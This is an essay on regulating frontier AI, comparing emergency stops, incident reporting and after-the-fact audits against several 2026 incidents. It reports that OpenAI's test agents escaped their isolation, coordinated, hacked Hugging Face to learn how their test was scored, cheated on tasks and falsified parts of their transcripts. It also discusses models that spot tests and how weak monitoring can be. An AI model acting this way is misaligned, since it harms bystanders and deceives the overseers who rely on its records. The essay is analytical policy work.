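Thirty-five seconds is a great improvement on two and a half hours, but at Knight's average rate it would still have been enough for about 52,000 trades and a loss of about $6 million. The 35 seconds also begin only once a person or program has decided to stop the job, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem, which was nearly eight weeks for the Medicare breach. OpenAI has partly addressed this delay. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that jobs now stop automatically if the company's monitoring detects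 that a model has reached the internet. But an agent that misuses access it legitimately has wouldn't trigger this automatic stop.

Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs. The company has separate procedures for withdrawing its public products, so the 35 seconds don't apply to an assistant that a bank or welfare office uses. Blocking a model's output also can't undo what an agent has already done, or stop an ordinary program that the agent has started on another computer.

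OpenAI has begun to set conditions for restarting too. It argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September escape, that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. It admitted that such documents can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI would be judging its own work, so this is a weaker check than the one on vaccine trials.

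### What governments have prepared

Australia's government ordered a rapid review after the breach and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation that the government consider compulsory AI safety reporting with fixed deadlines. The reports would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyberattacks. The government also plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise developers for failing to report cyber incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models. It hopes to pass a law in 2027.

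A reporting deadline would have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's record of the breach and its email, but not the 54 days before that, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Another recommendation might help more. It suggests a criminal offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harm its model causes. If courts counted monitoring as a reasonable step, developers would have a strong reason to look for incidents promptly.

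The government hasn't published the full review, and Albanese suggested national security was the reason. Some secrecy is understandable, but outsiders can't check whether officials now know whom to call at night. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find enough people with the skills to test models and investigate incidents.

American legislators have concentrated on shutting systems down. By August 2026 they were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to a news item on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Such a law could help with agents that escape during training. In the Medicare case, though, the agent had finished its work long before anyone would have thought to shut it down.

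Governments have done a little to rehearse their response to AI incidents. In 2024 CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, held two tabletop exercises with AI companies on responding to an AI security incident, and in January 2025 it published a playbook based on them. The playbook mainly covers how companies and agencies share information voluntarily. An exercise for a system like the welfare office's would have to include others, such as the bank, the caseworkers and the legal aid clinic, and test whether claimants still got their money.

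### What nobody can recall

Some effects outlast any stop. Nobody can make a stranger forget a medical record, for example.

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up most of the actions in the plan. It can delete the file from its own website, but it can't limit the users of existing copies, roll those copies back or shut them down. It usually can't warn the people who have them either. O'Brien and colleagues excluded openly available models from their proposal because they considered the restrictions largely unenforceable.

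A company also loses control of a model if its weights are stolen. In one of their hypothetical cases, someone leaks the weights of a powerful model, and people use it to work out how to bypass the safeguards of a better model from another company. The second company switches off its own model because it can't repair the safeguards fast enough, but it can't do anything about the leaked one. It gets a copy of the leaked model and uses it to train its defences before restoring customers' access.

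## Which harms would an audit after deployment miss or find too late?

Auditors of deployed systems learn from harm that has already happened, so they protect people mainly when the same harm would otherwise happen again. If an auditor finds that a welfare office has been wrongly freezing payments, the office can at least avoid doing the same to more families. But some harms have already reached everyone they will affect by the time an auditor finds them. Others happen before a company releases its system, end before the auditor arrives, are spread too thinly for anyone to trace, or are caused by a company that can't pay for them.

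### Harms that don't fit an audit schedule

The clearest case is a disaster that happens only once. If someone used an AI model to help make a biological weapon, an auditor might later establish exactly what the model had contributed, and other developers could learn from the report, but it would come too late for the people who had died. Auditors can still be useful if smaller failures happen first, which is a good reason to make companies report near misses, as the Irish Council for Civil Liberties wanted the EU to do.

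Even when a harm repeats, an audit may find it too late. If faults begin at random times, a yearly audit happens, on average, six months after a fault begins. If the analysis takes another two months, an office that wrongly freezes 100 families' payments a month will have frozen payments to 800 families before it gets the report. Quarterly audits would cut that to 350. But some harms are over in three days, and a yearly inspection has less than a 1 percent chance of falling within any particular three days. The auditor could reconstruct the events from logs, but only an automatic limit or an emergency stop could have ended the harm while it was happening.

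The system may also have changed by the time the auditor returns. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) put the gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so roughly three would come out between yearly audits. They expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways round its safeguards. Findings about governance, such as who can delay a release, stay accurate much longer. A yearly audit is therefore better suited to checking how a company makes decisions than what its latest model does.

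Audits of individual organisations can also miss harm that is spread across many of them. Suppose 20 employers in a city use the same hiring program, which wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified applicants. If the employers used different programs that made unrelated mistakes, a qualified person who applied to all 20 would almost certainly get past at least one. With a shared program, the same 10 percent may be rejected everywhere. An auditor who examined each employer separately would find the same 10 percent error rate each time, but would not learn whether the same people were rejected by all 20. Pooling the employers' records would show this. The possible effect of smartphones on teenagers' mental health is harder to trace because there is no set of decisions to pool.

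Finally, even if an audit promptly finds a harm and identifies the company responsible, it may not give that company a financial reason to take more care, as in the earlier example of a software company with only $20 million to lose.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage and never intended to.

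The agents were taking a test of how well they could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company left out some of the safeguards in its public products because it wanted to measure the agents' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access, but they got round these restrictions, contacted one another and reached the internet. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with the research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

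According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which were probably impossible, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed came from this group. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

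Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July. By then the agents had taken some of Hugging Face's internal data and private code, and had also attacked OpenAI's research systems.

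Under a law that covers only systems in public use, an auditor would have had nothing to examine, because there was no deployer, customer or consequential decision. An auditor who started by listing the people affected by OpenAI's products would also have left out Hugging Face, which was harmed as a bystander. Seven months earlier, Gomez and colleagues had pointed out that outside checks mostly don't cover the risks of companies using powerful models internally before release.

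The legal consequences were unclear too. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow News (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*) that hacking a website is a crime only if done knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack anyone. A civil claim could be easier because negligence doesn't require intent.

### Could an audit of internal use have helped?

Supporters of ex post audits can reply that a system running inside a company is already in use, so auditors should be able to examine it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier companies to examine internal use, information security and how the company makes safety decisions, as well as its public products.

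An auditor at OpenAI would have had plenty of evidence to find. In late May an internal team saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the same kind of evaluation. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it, according to OpenAI's August technical report. After an outage in early July, the company fixed the weaknesses it knew about. It resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet again the next day.

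An outsider who read these records in June might have asked why the evaluation was still running, but might also have missed how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI's own staff had the same records, and the leaders who handled the July outage didn't realise the extent of it. A rule made in advance, such as stopping any evaluation whose agents reach the internet until a senior person approves a restart, would have relied less on anyone's judgement during an incident. In this case the intervention plan looks like the more useful part of the proposal.

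Extending audits to internal use also weakens the argument for leaving training alone. The agents wrote their first note to one another during a training run on 12 May, and OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication and complicated forms of cheating had become more common as training went on. To understand what happened in July, an auditor would have had to examine the training as well. That would still be an ex post audit, since the training had already happened, but it would leave little distinction between regulating use and regulating development.

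The investigation by METR and Redwood gives some idea of what such audits would involve. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. This is far better access than most auditors get. But OpenAI decided which dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers also didn't examine how OpenAI had run its own investigation. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate.

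METR also admits that it didn't want to discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back. In July, METR had called on AI companies to log incidents of this kind systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

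### Models that suspect a test

Tests before release may be getting less reliable, which is another argument for auditing systems in use. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. A model that behaves well only when it identifies a situation as a possible test could pass every check before release and cause harm afterwards.

The break-in supports part of this argument. Some of the agents read the paper that described their test, and many reasoned at length about how the scoring program would judge them. OpenAI calls this *metagaming*. Models that can do this could presumably also work out what an auditor hopes to see. But these agents behaved very badly even though they knew they were being tested, so the case doesn't show that a model looks safer than it is when it suspects a test.

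Records of real use are harder to manipulate when somebody else keeps them. A bank's records show whether a claimant received her money, even if the welfare office's software reported otherwise. Real use can also expose faults in simple systems that cannot detect when they are being tested. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes software from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software seemed very accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospitals had to use it on patients before anyone could learn this from their records.

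An agent may be able to alter the records of its own work. METR found that agents falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, although the changes it saw were small. The agents were trying to deceive the scoring program, but an auditor would have read the same transcripts. A duty to keep logs should therefore require storing them where the system can't change them.

Auditing only the public version of a model can also mislead. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during this kind of test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. Suppose a model attempts an attack in 5 percent of runs without them and 0.05 percent with them. An auditor who ran the public version 1,000 times would have about a 60 percent chance of seeing no attacks, and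 might pass a model that was already dangerous inside the company.

Howard and LeCun could fairly cite the same measurement in their favour, because the model was identical in both conditions and most of the difference came from the system around it. But that is a reason to regulate how developers set up their own experiments, and laws on hiring software and credit scores don't cover those experiments.

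### Making harm easier to survive

Some researchers think both sides pay too much attention to AI companies. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Kapoor and Narayanan argue this more fully in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, where resilience means a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

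People can download models that are only months behind the most capable ones, so restrictions on the leading companies gain a few months at most. To gain more time, a government would have to control who may publish a model, and perhaps what researchers may share. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict encryption software because it feared the software would help criminals, but it later gave up. Encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

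Resilience measures act later in the chain of events. Companies that make DNA to order can screen the orders, which makes a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker uses AI. When computer worms began to cause damage across the internet, people responded with better browsers, faster fixes, automated testing and rewards for reporting flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that this period was painful, since for a while teenagers could bring down major websites.

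The break-in is mixed evidence for Kapoor and Narayanan's view. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it four days before OpenAI realised that its agents were involved. It had also replaced some of the stolen credentials before OpenAI warned it about them. But the agents still got in, even though Hugging Face is a technology company. Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI's email. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves list schools, hospitals and small government agencies among the places that badly need better defences.

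Resilience also raises the question of who should pay. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that AI companies don't bear the cost, but then potential victims or taxpayers have to. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build defences, and to publish the details so that others in the industry could study them. A levy on frontier developers could make payments like this routine.

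The larger problem is that nobody is in charge of resilience. Legislators would have to fund it, agencies would have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and local governments would have to do the work. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American federal government is bad at this kind of policy. They think this is partly why restricting a few companies looks so attractive.

The same approach could protect people's rights fairly cheaply. If anyone whose benefits stopped could get an emergency payment within two days, a wrongful freeze would do much less damage, whether it came from a biased score, a software fault or a tired caseworker. But the office would still need an audit to discover that it was treating some people as suspects because of where they were born.

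### Illinois orders yearly audits

Legislators have started to combine checks before release with checks after it. In early July 2026, just before the break-in, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, which requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The bill had passed with broad support, according to *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026).

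The Transparency Coalition, which favours the law and commented on the bill's wording, describes the main duties in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Each developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its systems and governs itself, and update it every year. It must also publish a report before releasing a new or modified frontier model. The law has rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, so outsiders can read more than they can under California's AB 1405.

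The audits cover developers' safety practices, so they will probably resemble a security attestation more than a count of people harmed. An auditor could still have usefully asked OpenAI, for example, what its staff do when a security tool raises an alert about an evaluation. But the audits are yearly, so the company would have to ask such questions itself between them.

It is also uncertain who will do the audits. A newspaper column reproduced in Bramwell's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) complains that the Illinois law describes "a profession that does not exist". Illinois has ordered audits before Virginia or California has a working system for deciding who is fit to do them. Virginia's legislators have asked a commission to recommend a licensing system for auditors, and a bill could follow in early 2027.

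The shortage of auditors may be easier to fix for frontier AI than for hiring systems, because there are so few frontier developers. If ten audits a year each took 15 specialists three months, and each specialist worked on three audits, 50 people would be enough. But they would need rare skills, and the companies they audited could often offer them better-paid jobs. Each audit could also involve a huge amount of material. The METR and Redwood researchers had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

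### Deeper audits and a power to block training

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes a system that would keep up with rapid changes better than a yearly audit. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, return after a major release or serious incident, and monitor fast-changing parts of the system automatically. Of its four levels of assurance, the paper recommends the first, which matches the best current practice, as a minimum for frontier AI. It says the most advanced companies should soon reach the second, where auditors see more confidential information, rely less on what the company tells them and assess the company as a whole.

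The measures, all still proposals, also include a body to supervise the auditors and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. Governments that buy frontier AI would require suppliers to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks, which would help when a company couldn't otherwise pay for the harm it causes.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in November 2026 with a plan that would require outside testing of frontier models and let the government block training it considered too risky. That power could prevent a disaster that happens only once, which no audit of a deployed system can do. But it would depend on the kind of prediction that LeCun and others think nobody can make.

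David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. The suspicion has some basis. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed SB 315 before it passed. A company with a large safety team can meet such rules more cheaply than a newcomer can. But companies may also support a rule because they want competitors to match their own precautions. A law limited to frontier developers spares most startups, and a power to block training would apply first to companies like Anthropic. Capture seems more likely in the details, especially in who writes the safety standards and who chooses the auditors.

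| Type of harm | Illinois SB 315 | Brundage and colleagues | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disaster that happens once | Risk framework and reports before release | Checks on misuse and unintended behaviour | Outside tests and a power to block training |
| Harm before release | Partly, through checks on security and governance | Yes, including internal use | Yes, where the training itself is risky |
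| Harm that spreads quickly | Little help from a yearly audit | Automatic monitoring and reviews after incidents | Only by acting beforehand |
| Harm spread across society | Only if it counts as catastrophic | Some, such as addiction to AI | Not the main purpose |
| Harm the company can't pay for | Not the main purpose | Insurance for government suppliers | Not the main purpose |
| Discrimination and unfair procedures | Not the main purpose | Not a named category | Not the main purpose |

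### Who is left out

Most of this effort concerns catastrophe. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, compares the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois and describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Brundage and colleagues consider a wider range of risks, including theft of users' data and AI that encourages self-harm, but none of their four categories is about discrimination or due process.

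The welfare office's fraud score may be doing exactly what the city ordered, so an auditor might not be able to classify its harms as unintended behaviour, even though that category includes errors that harm third parties. SB 315 also doesn't cover the company that built the score, because it isn't a frontier developer. If the company had built the score on a frontier model, the Illinois auditors would examine how the model's developer manages catastrophic risks. They could give that developer an excellent report while the welfare office froze the payments of 11 percent of its honest foreign-born claimants.
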